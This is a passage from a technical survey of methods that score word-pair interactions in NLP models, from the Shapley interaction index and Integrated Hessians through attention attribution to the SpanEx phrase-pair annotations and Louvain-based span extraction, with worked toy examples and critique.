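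The index comes from game theory and decision theory. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived it from a few conditions. The index must be linear in the model, a word that always adds the same amount must not interact with any other word, and renaming the words must not change the scores. The score of i and j must also equal the Shapley value of i when j is always visible, minus its Shapley value when j is always hidden. Grabisch and Roubens proved that only this index meets all the conditions and reduces to the Shapley value for single words.

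The same conditions lead to a different index if we start instead from the Banzhaf value, which weights all sets S equally. For the two pairs in model C, this index gives 3/4 and −1/4. Nothing about the model makes one version more correct than the other, so the exact size of a pair score is partly a convention.

The scores also don't add up to the model's output. In the earlier study-room classifier, whose output includes the term 2·desk·lamp·book, each of the three pairs of objects gets an index of 1. The indices add up to 3, but the joint effect is 2.

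The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on black-box models. But 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs, each with 2⁹⁸ possible sets S, so in practice one uses a random sample of sets. With 200 sets per pair and four model runs per set, filling the table takes almost four million runs.

### Integrated Hessians

Methods with access to the network's internals avoid most of these runs by using derivatives. A second derivative measures how fast the output's slope with respect to one input changes as another input changes, which is the continuous counterpart of an interaction. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. Like the gradient, it describes the model only very close to the given input.

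Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore apply Integrated Gradients twice. A token's Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much each token contributes to that score. For two different inputs i and j, with baseline x′, the answer is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

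The diagonal cell Γᵢᵢ has the same form plus a first-derivative term. Janizek and colleagues prove that each row of the table adds up to its token's Integrated Gradients score, and that the whole table adds up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline.

We can check this on model A with a baseline of zero. The second derivative for "women" and "men" is 1 everywhere, so their cell is the double integral of αβ, which is ¼. On the diagonal, the slope for "women" equals the value of "men", which is αβ on the path, so the extra term also integrates to ¼.

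| Model A | women | men | running | walking | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| men | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| running | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| walking | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Each row adds up to ½, the token's Integrated Gradients score from before, and the whole table adds up to the model's output of 2. Model B has the same row sums, but its off-diagonal ¼ entries are in different cells, so the tables distinguish the two models even though their highlights are identical.

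Half of every product ends up on the diagonal, so the off-diagonal cells understate how much of the output depends on combinations. In model A, "women" has no effect of its own but still gets ¼ on the diagonal. This doesn't fit Janizek and colleagues' description of the diagonal as a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions with all others. The SHAP-based table for tree ensembles is easier to read because it puts ½ in each of the two cells for "women" and "men" and 0 on the diagonal.

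Janizek and colleagues compared two models on the film review "this movie was not bad". A small transformer correctly predicted that the review was positive, while a simpler convolutional network predicted that it was negative. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", whereas the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This explanation for the difference is convincing, but the paper relies on individual examples like this one for text. Its systematic tests use simulated numerical data.

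The sign of an interaction in those examples is also easy to misread. When a review applied several negative adjectives to the same film, the adjectives interacted positively with each other because they were redundant. The output measured positive sentiment, and each additional adjective lowered it by less than it would have alone. A positive interaction means synergy only when the words raise the score.

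Integrated Hessians requires access to the network's weights. It also fails on networks built from ReLU units, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. These units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Janizek and colleagues replace them with a smooth approximation, without retraining, so the explanation describes a slightly altered network. Around 50 points on the path are often enough, and Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 generally sufficed. Since one pass through the second derivatives can score one token against all the others, 100 tokens take roughly 5,000 to 30,000 passes.

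### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, a method that separates finding interactions from scoring them. It needs only the model's outputs and takes far fewer runs than the Shapley interaction index.

To find interactions, it computes Δᵢⱼ in just two contexts, one with all other tokens visible and one with all of them masked, then averages the squared results. For 100 tokens, this requires 10,102 runs: one on the intact text, one on the fully masked text, 100 with one token hidden, 100 with only one token visible, 4,950 with a pair hidden, and 4,950 with only a pair visible.

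Next, it takes the pairs with the highest scores (the top three in the paper's sentiment examples) and merges any that share a token. If "women" interacts with "men" and "men" with "walking", the three words become one group. Finally, it scores each group by showing it alone:

$$\phi(G) = f(G) - f(\varnothing).$$

This works perfectly for model A. Only the two matched pairs have a detection score above zero, so each pair forms its own group with a score of 1. The group scores add up to the output as long as tokens in different groups don't interact.

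In model C, squaring the interactions hides which words the model compared. "Women" and "men" have an interaction of 1 when the verbs are masked and 0 when they are visible. "Women" and "running" have an interaction of 0 when the other two words are masked and −1 when they are visible. Squaring removes the sign, so both pairs score ½, as do the other four. Whichever three pairs rank highest, they merge into a group of three or four words. All four words do interact, but keeping the signs would also have shown which ones the model compared.

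The detection step also assumes that two contexts are enough. Tsang and colleagues tested this by adding randomly chosen contexts one at a time and checking how much the list of top pairs changed. With BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once, the second context changed the list considerably and later ones changed it much less. This suggests that using more than two contexts would add little for film reviews. But reviews rarely require matching words across two texts, so two contexts may not be enough for fact-checking.

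Archipelago's scoring step measures a group's total effect, while the other methods measure interaction. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a positive-sentiment score by 2 and together lower it by 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, but Archipelago gives the group −3. Tsang and colleagues argue that users expect a negative score for a pair of negative words, and that interaction values are good for detecting combinations but confusing as a measure of what they contribute. This is a fair point about how to display results, but a group score includes the words' separate effects, so a pair can score highly without any interaction.

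In the paper's main comparison, which used film reviews with human sentiment labels for phrases, Archipelago's scores correlated with the labels at 0.84, against 0.13 for Integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. But the labels record how positive a phrase is, which an interaction index does not measure. Adding up ordinary Integrated Gradients scores within each phrase gave a correlation of 0.74. The comparison is evidence that people find group scores more plausible, but not that the other methods detect the wrong pairs.

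### Scores with a direction

All the scores so far are symmetric, so "women" with "men" gets the same value as "men" with "women". Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, propose Bivariate Shapley, which gives each pair two scores. The score of i given j is

$$B_{i|j} = \sum_{S \ni j,\; i \notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

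This is the Shapley value formula, restricted to sets that contain j. If we reveal the words in random order, the formula counts i's contribution only when j appears before i.

Suppose "good" alone gives a review a score of 1, "very" alone gives 0 and "very good" gives 1.5. The Shapley value of "very" is 0.25, all of which comes from orders where "good" appeared first, so "very" matters only when "good" is present. The Shapley value of "good" is 1.25, of which 0.75 comes from orders where "very" appeared first, so "good" matters either way. The symmetric interaction is 0.5 and doesn't show which word depends on the other.

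Masoomi and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". Shapley values assigned "surprisingly" a strong influence towards a positive verdict. But "surprisingly" had no influence when "worst" was present, while "worst" kept its influence alongside "surprisingly". "Worst" and "awful" each had no influence when the other was present, so the model treated them as interchangeable.

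The difference between the two directed scores reflects which word is stronger, while the interaction itself is symmetric. In the "very good" example, the scores differ by 0.5, half the difference between what "good" and "very" contribute alone. In longer texts, the difference is a weighted average of how much more one word contributes than the other, each measured with the other hidden.

A zero in Bivariate Shapley means that one word makes the other redundant, whereas in the other tables it means that the two words act independently. In Bivariate Shapley, words that act independently get scores well above zero, as "women" does given "running" in model A. The table below shows each method's scores for a matched pair ("women" and "men") and an unmatched pair ("women" and "running").

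| | Model A, matched | Model A, unmatched | Model C, matched | Model C, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Integrated Hessians, one cell | 1/4 | 0 | 3/16 | −1/16 |
| Archipelago, detection score | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

To test the directed scores, Masoomi and colleagues masked the words that their method identified as redundant. On film reviews, accuracy stayed at 100%, while masking the other words reduced it to 54%. But the redundant words made up only 3.5% of the text, and masking the other 96.5% would damage most predictions, so this result is weak evidence for the directions.

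Bivariate Shapley treats the model as a black box and requires a moderate amount of computation. Revealing 100 tokens in one random order takes about 100 runs of the model and provides a sample for every pair, so 1,000 orders take about 100,000 runs. For reviews of up to 400 words, Masoomi and colleagues needed 207 seconds per review with random sampling and 1.9 seconds with a slightly less accurate approximation based on regression. Computation still limits large evaluations. Sun and colleagues compared explanation methods on only 4,000 examples from each part of their datasets, mainly because the Shapley-based methods required so much of it. They also scored only pairs with one token in each text. If 100 tokens are divided into a claim of 20 and evidence of 80, this leaves 1,600 pairs instead of 4,950.

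### Attention between tokens

A transformer already produces a table of attention weights between tokens in every head of every layer, which seems to make this computation unnecessary. The earlier disagreement about attention concerned highlights, where the weights form a single list, but the arguments on both sides also apply to pairs.

Critics found that attention weights often don't reflect how much each token influences a prediction. Jain and Wallace constructed alternative weights that left predictions unchanged, and reported that the learned weights correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, set the largest attention weights to zero and often had to remove many before the model's decision changed. When they also used gradients to rank the weights, they usually had to remove fewer.

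Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model can have several valid explanations, so the existence of other weights doesn't make the learned ones meaningless. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It performed better with them than with uniform or deliberately misleading weights, so the learned weights carried information about which words mattered for the task. On some datasets, however, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, which leaves little for attention to explain there.

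A pair explanation has to show that the model compared the two words, but neither side tested whether a large weight between them means that it did.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, keep the weights but measure how much the output depends on them. They apply Integrated Gradients to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. If A is the set of attention matrices in a layer and A_h the matrix of one head, the scores are

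$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices cell by cell. At α = 0 no token attends to any other in that layer, and at α = 1 all weights have their actual values. Adding up the scores over heads gives one table per layer.

In a pair of sentences that BERT classified as a contradiction, one head gave large attention weights to the token that separates the two sentences, but those weights had little effect on the output. The largest attribution scores linked "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second, which is a sensible reason to label the pair a contradiction.

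Hao and colleagues also tested the scores by intervention. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution scores from every layer reduced accuracy drastically, while removing heads chosen by their average attention had a smaller effect. They also inserted the highest-scoring word patterns into new examples, and a single pattern in the premise reduced accuracy on entailment from 82.87% to 0.8%. The first result concerns whole heads, not pairs of words, but the second is direct evidence that the method finds combinations the model relies on.

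An attention attribution measures how much the output depends on one connection, not whether two tokens interact. A connection can score highly because it passes along one word's own contribution, without the model comparing anything. Positions in later layers also no longer stand for single words. In one entailment example from Hao and colleagues, the token "supplement" first collected information from its own sentence and then from "add something extra" in the other sentence. A score between two positions in a later layer may therefore concern whole phrases.

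The method takes little compute. Twenty steps were enough, and a 128-token text took about one second for BERT on a 2017-era graphics card. The method requires the attention weights and their gradients, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text. Sun and colleagues used a layer-by-layer variant that Ye and others proposed in 2021, which also builds on Integrated Gradients.

### Models that encode two texts separately

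Search engines and similar systems often use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers separately, then compares the two lists with a dot product. The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, so each product combines a pair of numbers, one from each text. Model A has this form if the premise becomes (women, running) and the hypothesis becomes (men, walking). Changing the second list to (walking, men) gives Model B.

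In 2020, Eberle and colleagues used this structure in a method called BiLRP. For every position m in the two lists, BiLRP divides the number at that position among the tokens of the text it came from. It passes the number backwards through the network and splits it at each unit according to what each input contributed. If token i receives rᵢᵐ and token j of the other text receives sⱼᵐ, the score of the pair is the sum of rᵢᵐ·sⱼᵐ over all positions. On model A this gives 1 for each matched pair and 0 for the other two pairs across the texts. Each text needs one backward pass per position, regardless of the number of pairs, so lists with 768 positions, a common size, require 768 passes for each text.

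Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó extended Integrated Gradients to such models in 2023. They move each text from a neutral reference to its actual value and combine the resulting derivatives into a table of token pairs. If a and b are the texts and a′ and b′ their references, the whole table adds up to

$$f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b'),$$

which is the interaction formula with whole texts in place of words. In their experiments, a few pairs of tokens, mostly nouns and verbs, often accounted for a large part of the similarity score.

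For semantic search, these methods come close to showing directly which words the model matched. They don't work for most fact-checking models, which process the claim and the evidence together and can compare them in any layer. A high similarity score also doesn't mean the evidence supports the claim, since evidence that refutes a claim is often very similar to it.

### What replaces a masked token

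Every method so far compares the actual text with a version that has something missing, and what replaces the missing part can completely change a pair's score. For example, a model might output 1 if two sentences name different subjects, and 0 if the subjects are the same or one of them is blank. Suppose we want to score the pair "women" in the premise and "men" in the hypothesis.

| Replacement for a hidden word | Both visible | Only "women" | Only "men" | Neither | Interaction |
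|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Dogs" in both places | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A different random noun in each place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows use the same model. With blanks, the two words appear to work together. With "dogs", each seems to make the other redundant, because women and dogs differ just as women and men do. With random nouns, every version is a contradiction, so no interaction remains. Each result is correct for its own comparison. To learn why the sentences conflict, as opposed to giving no information about the subject, a user needs the comparison with blanks.

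Archipelago hides words by replacing them with underscores. Tsang and colleagues argue that an underscore has no meaning and so should not interact with the visible words. This is reasonable for a few underscores, but half of the method's comparisons use a text with at most two real words, and few models were trained on such texts.

Integrated Hessians requires the same choice for its baseline embedding. When no baseline is naturally neutral, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over many baselines from the training data. This makes the result depend less on any single baseline, but it moves the explanation towards the third row of the table. In attention attribution, the baseline is a layer with no attention. Halfway along the path, each token's weights sum to one half, although in normal operation they always sum to one.

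An explanation of a pair should therefore state what replaced the hidden words. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with a second kind of replacement. If the top pairs change, the scores depend on the replacement at least as much as on the model.

### Cost and use with current models

| Method | Access | Work for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Outputs | About 4 million runs with 200 samples per pair |
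| Integrated Hessians | Weights and second derivatives | About 5,000 to 30,000 derivative passes |
| Archipelago | Outputs | 10,102 runs, plus one for each group |
| Bivariate Shapley | Outputs | About 100,000 runs with 1,000 random orders |
| Attention attribution | Attention weights and gradients | 20 steps, about a second for BERT |
| BiLRP | Weights | One backward pass per list position and text |

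Almost all the experiments with these methods used BERT or smaller networks. Today's large language models are mostly decoders, which read from left to right and generate an answer one token at a time. Sun reports in a July 2026 thesis that researchers have recently adapted single-token highlights to decoders and to answers of several tokens. The pairwise methods in Sun's overview all date from 2020 to 2023. Much of the newer work on large models, including SPEX and ProxySPEX, searches for combinations of any size instead of scoring every pair.

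The black-box methods need little change for a decoder. As in SPEX, f(S) can measure how probable the model's original answer remains, so each masked prompt takes one run and the model doesn't have to generate new text. This requires an interface that returns the probability of a given answer. A bigger obstacle is that the number of runs grows with the square of the prompt's length. Archipelago would need about 100 million runs for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

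In attention-based tables, the direction of a score also depends on the order of the texts in the prompt. A token in a decoder can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so if the evidence comes before the claim, words in the claim can attend to the evidence but not the reverse. This leaves half of the table empty, and swapping the two texts would empty the other half instead. The direction of a score is therefore not by itself evidence of how the model reasons.

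## Pairs of phrases: what people mark and what can be extracted from models

A table of token pairs can show which words a model matched, but a single pair is often hard to interpret. For the earlier claim about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the USA, Sun suggests that the highest-scoring token pairs might be "Rodney" with "Rodney" and "USA" with "California". The first pair could refer to the man or the riots, and the second includes nothing about a county or its population. Readers can follow both steps if the explanation instead pairs "Rodney King riots" with the same phrase in the evidence, and "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

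Explanation methods also disagree about which word in a phrase to mark. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six highlight methods on a natural language inference model. In 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the man", the plain gradient marked the noun 99% of the time. In almost half of those cases, the gradient multiplied by the embedding marked the determiner instead. If pairwise versions of these methods have the same preferences, one would link "man" with "woman" and another would link "the" with "a", even though both links connect the same two phrases.

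Phrases may be easier to read than single words, but an experiment by Kamp and colleagues doesn't show that they make methods agree more. Average agreement between two methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for spans, on a scale where 0.5 means the methods marked nothing in common and 1 means they marked exactly the same things. But chance agreement is also higher for spans, because a text has fewer spans than tokens. When Kamp and colleagues compared each method's scores with a randomly shuffled copy, agreement averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans, so real agreement exceeded this baseline by only about 0.03 in both cases.

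### Phrases built from neighbouring words

Some earlier methods scored phrases, but they built them from neighbouring words. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and others introduced in 2018, splits a recurrent network's output into the part that comes from a chosen phrase and the rest. A later version starts with single words and merges them into larger and larger groups.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts one span in two until only single words remain, which takes n − 1 cuts for a text of n words. At each step, it uses the Shapley interaction index to measure the interaction between the two parts that each possible cut would create, and cuts where the interaction is weakest. HEDGE scores each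 span by running the model on that span alone and subtracting the highest score among the other classes from the predicted class's score.

For the negative review "a waste of good performance", LIME picks out "waste" and contextual decomposition picks out "waste of". HEDGE gives its highest score to "waste of good", which shows that the negative words around "good" outweighed it.

To save computation, HEDGE measures each interaction using only a few nearby spans as context. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that words usually interact most strongly with their neighbours. That assumption is reasonable for film reviews, the only texts in their experiments, but poor for natural language inference, where the answer depends on words in different sentences.

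The hierarchy itself is a bigger obstacle, because any two spans in it must be either separate or one inside the other. If the words of the running example are numbered from 1 to 8, starting with the premise, "women" is word 2 and "men" is word 6, so the shortest unbroken span containing both runs from 2 to 6. The span for "running" and "walking" runs from 4 to 8. These two spans overlap, but neither contains the other, so no hierarchy can include both.

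Model B, which compares "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men", does not have this problem. Its stretches run from word 2 to word 8 and from word 4 to word 6, so the second fits inside the first. A hierarchy can therefore show the unreasonable matching but not the reasonable one, at least when both sentences have the same word order. Even a stretch that fits, such as "running Two men", isn't a meaningful phrase.

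Integrated Directional Gradients, which Sikdar and others proposed in 2021, has the same limitation. It adds up the scores of embedding dimensions to score words, then phrases, then the whole sentence, following a tree of the sentence's grammatical phrases. The premise and the hypothesis have separate trees, so no phrase can contain both "women" and "men". Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that hierarchical methods in general can only show interactions between neighbouring spans.

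One exception is *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), which drops the rule that only neighbours may join. It measures how much one set of words changes the explanation of another, wherever the two are in the text, so it could join "women" directly with "men". But it needs about n² attribution scores for a text of n words (10,000 for 100 words), and *PE* (2024) criticises it as slow. Its groups can also contain words scattered across the text, which brings back the original readability problem.

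### How people marked phrase pairs in SpanEx

Ray Choudhury and colleagues wanted to know which phrases people connect before trying to extract such connections from models. They created SpanEx, a dataset of 7,071 examples, with 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, in which the three labels are about equally common. After training on 200 examples from each source, three professional annotators marked pairs of related phrases in every example.

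Each pair has one span from the premise or evidence and one from the hypothesis or claim. Annotators marked spans at two levels. A high-level span is the longest meaningful phrase, short of the whole text, that has a clear relation to a phrase in the other text. A low-level span is the shortest such phrase. In the running example, the high-level pairs are "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking", while the low-level pairs are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking".

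Annotators also labelled the relation in each pair. Synonyms mean the same thing, and antonyms are incompatible. A hypernym is a more general description, as "a couple" is of "two married people". SpanEx uses these terms more loosely than a dictionary does, treating "one tan girl" and "a boy" as antonyms, for example. The software also linked words that appear in both texts and marked as "danglers" any spans that the annotators had left without a partner.

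The relations come from natural logic, which MacCartney and Manning described in 2014. It is a way to infer whether one sentence follows from another by comparing their phrases, without translating either sentence into formal logic. In SpanEx, the relations determine the label as follows.

| Label | What the phrase pairs must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | At least one pair of antonyms | "women" in the premise, "men" in the hypothesis |
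| Entailment | Every phrase in the hypothesis has an equivalent or more specific partner in the premise | "French dinner" in the premise, "dinner" in the hypothesis |
| Neutral | Some phrase in the hypothesis is more specific than its partner or has no partner, and there are no antonyms | "a couple" in the premise, "two married people" in the hypothesis |

The same rules apply to FEVER, with supported claims as entailment, refuted claims as contradiction, and claims without enough evidence as neutral.

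These rules fail when a word such as "nobody" reverses the direction of the inference. "Nobody ate dinner" entails "Nobody ate a French dinner", although the hypothesis is more specific than the premise. SpanEx contains no entailment example with such a pair because its rules don't allow one.

SpanEx annotators saw the correct label before they started and had to correct any example that broke the rules for its label. The link between antonyms and contradictions is therefore built into the task. The dataset records how people justify an answer they already know, which may differ from how they would reach it themselves. Someone who knows that two sentences contradict each other will look for opposites and may overlook a phrase that casts doubt on the answer.

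Ray Choudhury and colleagues also discarded the 16.8% of FEVER examples with more than one evidence sentence, because these would have required links between the evidence sentences. The Rodney King claim is this kind of case. It needs evidence from two pages, so a complete explanation must connect the pages to each other as well as to the claim. SpanEx therefore leaves out some of the cases where distant phrases matter most.

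### How far the annotators agreed

The table below shows the share of marked pairs that all three annotators marked. In the "overlapping spans" column, two pairs count as the same if they share at least one word on each side. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| | Identical spans | Overlapping spans | Kappa for the relation, identical spans |
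|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, low level | 11% | 20% | 0.86 |
| SNLI, high level | 24% | 65% | 0.85 |
| FEVER, low level | 15% | 33% | 0.92 |
| FEVER, high level | 33% | 68% | 0.71 |

At the high level, annotators mostly connected the same parts but disagreed about where the phrases began and ended. At the low level, the overlap criterion helps less, and many pairs came from only one annotator. Ray Choudhury and colleagues interpret these pairs as complementary reasons for the same answer. This is plausible in the running example, where one person might pair "women" with "men" and another "running" with "walking", and both would be right.

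The kappa values are high, but they cover only the pairs that all three annotators marked, a small minority at the low level. Knowing the label also made agreement easier, since annotators could use the antonym relation only in contradictions.

Annotators also agreed more on some relations than on others. In FEVER, all three chose identical high-level spans for 47% of synonym pairs but only 9% of antonym pairs. Synonyms are often names, which have clear boundaries, while a contradiction may depend on a longer part of the sentence. In an evaluation, an extracted explanation can therefore identify the right contradiction and still fail to match any one annotator's spans.

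### Do models rely on the phrases that people mark?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether the marked phrases also affect models' predictions. For each task, they trained four versions of BERT and two of its successor, RoBERTa. They then removed the marked phrases from the input, or kept only those phrases, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class changed and how often the models still gave the correct answer.

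They compared the human pairs with two baselines. The random-phrase baseline picks both spans at random. The part-phrase baseline pairs one annotated span with a random span from the other text. If one text were enough for the model to answer, the part-phrase baseline should do about as well as the human pairs.

Removing more words usually changes the output more, so they divided the scores by the number of affected tokens. The table shows the average drop in probability per removed token for SNLI. For each label, it uses the relation that should matter most under natural logic, or the higher-scoring one if there are two.

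| SNLI label | Low-level human pairs | High-level human pairs | Part-phrase baseline | Random-phrase baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Entailment | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Neutral | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

For contradictions, removing low-level antonyms lowered the probability about four times as much per token as removing part-phrase pairs. Neutral examples showed a similar pattern. For entailment, however, the part-phrase baseline did better than the human pairs at both levels.

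The test may explain this exception. Suppose the premise mentions a "French dinner" and the hypothesis a "dinner". If we remove both phrases, the shortened premise still entails the shortened hypothesis. But if we remove "French dinner" from the premise and an unrelated word from the hypothesis, nothing in the premise supports "dinner" any more, so the model should no longer predict entailment. A model that compares the right phrases would therefore do badly on this test.

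Dividing by length also favours short spans. If removing "women" and removing "two women" each lower the probability by 0.4, the shorter span scores 0.4 and the longer one 0.2. Low-level spans usually have only one word, so part of their advantage may come from length. The detailed results list the baselines only alongside the high-level spans, which leaves this possibility open.

Long spans are a particular problem in FEVER, where high-level antonyms average 6.5 tokens, compared with 4.4 in SNLI. For refuted claims, these antonyms scored 0.045 per token, below the random-phrase baseline (0.065) and the part-phrase baseline (0.080). Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the long spans contain many words the models don't need.

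Their overall summary ranks the relation that should matter most against the alternatives. Across 36 comparisons, this relation came first in 23 (64%), in the upper half in another 11 (31%), and in the lower half in 2 (5%). It came first in 14 of the 18 SNLI comparisons, but in only 2 of the 9 for high-level spans in FEVER. The 18 low-level comparisons rank relations only against each other, without the baselines, so the 64% overstates how often the human pairs beat random phrases.

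Two other results support the view that models and people rely on similar phrases. Removing a pair had a larger effect when more annotators had marked it. And the two BERT models that distinguish upper and lower case depended least on the relevant relations in refuted and neutral FEVER examples. These two models also classified the annotated examples much less accurately, with F1 scores of 68.9% and 46.8%, while the others scored above 81%. But their errors explain the weaker dependence, because the annotations justify the correct label and so can't explain the prediction of a different one.

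The experiment does not show that the models compared the two phrases in each pair. The annotations have no importance scores, so Ray Choudhury and colleagues could not rank the pairs and remove them one at a time, and they removed all the marked pairs of a given type together. In the running example, this removes "women", "men", "running" and "walking", and the output falls from 2 to 0 in both model A and model B. The test gives the same result whether or not a model matches the phrases as people do. It is good evidence that the models use many of the words people consider relevant. Testing the pairing would require removing one pair at a time and comparing the effect with that of removing a mismatched pair of the same words.

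### Extracting phrase pairs from a model

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also developed a method for extracting phrase pairs without human annotations. It starts from attention weights, which are problematic as evidence, but it could use any table of token-pair scores instead.

The first step is to choose one attention head in the model's last layer, since different heads capture different relations and averaging would mix them. BERT makes its prediction from a single vector that represents the whole input. Ray Choudhury and colleagues divide this vector into one slice per head and look for the slice that contributes most to the predicted class. One version estimates each slice's contribution from the classifier's existing weights. Another trains a new classifier that learns how much weight to give each slice.

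Both versions assume that each slice belongs to one head. But in BERT, later parts of the layer mix the heads' outputs before producing the final vector, so this assumption is doubtful. The first version also uses only the sign of each number in the vector, not its size, so it may not select the most important head. Suppose one slice contains the value 10 with a weight of 0.1, and another contains 0.1 with a weight of 1. The first slice contributes 1 to the class score and the second only 0.1, but this version would select the second.

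The second step turns the chosen head's attention weights into a graph. Every token is a node, and the weight between two tokens is the strength of the link between them. The method keeps only links between the two texts, so "women" can link to "men" but not to "running".

Next, the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and others published in 2008, divides the graph into communities, groups of tokens with strong links to each other. It looks for a division with high modularity. This is the share of link weight that falls inside the groups, minus the share one would expect if the links were random. For links without a direction, the formula is

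$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where m is the total weight of all links, L_c is the weight of the links inside group c, and d_c is the sum of the link weights of all tokens in the group. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use a version for links with a direction, because attention from one token to another can differ from attention the other way.

For example, suppose the links between "women" and "men" and between "running" and "walking" each have a weight of 0.8, and the two mismatched links each have a weight of 0.1. Grouping the words into the two matching pairs gives a modularity of 0.39. Putting all four words into one group gives 0, and grouping the mismatched pairs gives −0.39. Louvain starts with every token in its own group and moves tokens to neighbouring groups as long as this increases modularity. Here it finds the matching pairs without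 requiring the number of groups in advance or testing every possible combination of phrases.

Within each community, the fourth step joins adjacent tokens from the same text into spans, then pairs every span from one text with every span from the other. Each pair's score is the sum of the link weights between its tokens, and the explanation is the list of pairs ranked by score.

The fourth step explains why some extracted phrases are incomplete. In the running example, "two" occurs in both sentences, so its occurrences may be strongly linked and form their own community. The method would then extract "women" with "men" and miss "two women". A community can also be too large. If all four contradictory words fall into one community, the method produces four pairs, including "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men", and has to rely on the scores to rank these mismatched pairs lower.

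For SNLI, Ray Choudhury and colleagues show several examples of the top-ranked pair.

| Label | Extracted pair | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "One tan girl" and "a boy" | Correct |
| Contradiction | "feeling" and "is" | Incorrect |
| Entailment | "ocean waves" and "beach" | Correct |
| Entailment | "hand" and "together" | Incorrect |
| Neutral | "A couple" and "married" | Correct |
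| Neutral | "girl" and "daughter" | Correct |
| Neutral | "while" and "watches" | Incorrect |

In the second entailment example, the premise describes a couple walking "hand in hand", but the method extracted only "hand". The full phrase would have been a sensible match for "together", so the method failed to find the right boundaries. The words "while" and "watches", by contrast, have no obvious relation. These judgements concern plausibility, though, and a strange pair may either be an error in the explanation or correctly show that the model relies on something strange.

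The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. When the models saw only the three highest-ranked pairs, they kept their accuracy much better than with the baselines, and the probability of the original prediction held up slightly better. But removing the three pairs lowered that probability much less than removing the baseline phrases did. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the explanations are often sufficient but not always comprehensive. The second conclusion understates the problem, because removing the most important phrases should lower the probability more than removing random ones.

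Better token scores may not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues later ran the Louvain step on three kinds of token-pair scores, and comprehensiveness was still low compared with other explanations. They suspect that the Louvain step is partly responsible. Louvain finds groups of strongly linked tokens, but these groups don't have to contain everything the model needs.

The method also doesn't identify the relation between two phrases. It can extract "women" and "men" but doesn't show whether the model treated them as opposites. Unlike the annotators, it doesn't produce both high-level and low-level pairs.

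### Models that reason over spans by design

Researchers can build a model whose answer must depend on separate decisions about phrases, instead of extracting phrases from a finished model. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, called SLR-NLI.

SLR-NLI divides the hypothesis at its noun phrases, so "Two men are walking" becomes "Two men" and "are walking". It also joins neighbouring pieces into longer spans, in case the meaning depends on several of them together. For each span, a BERT model receives the whole premise, along with a copy of the hypothesis in which everything except that span is masked. Two detectors then each give the span a score between 0 and 1, one for contradicting the premise and the other for adding information that the premise doesn't support.

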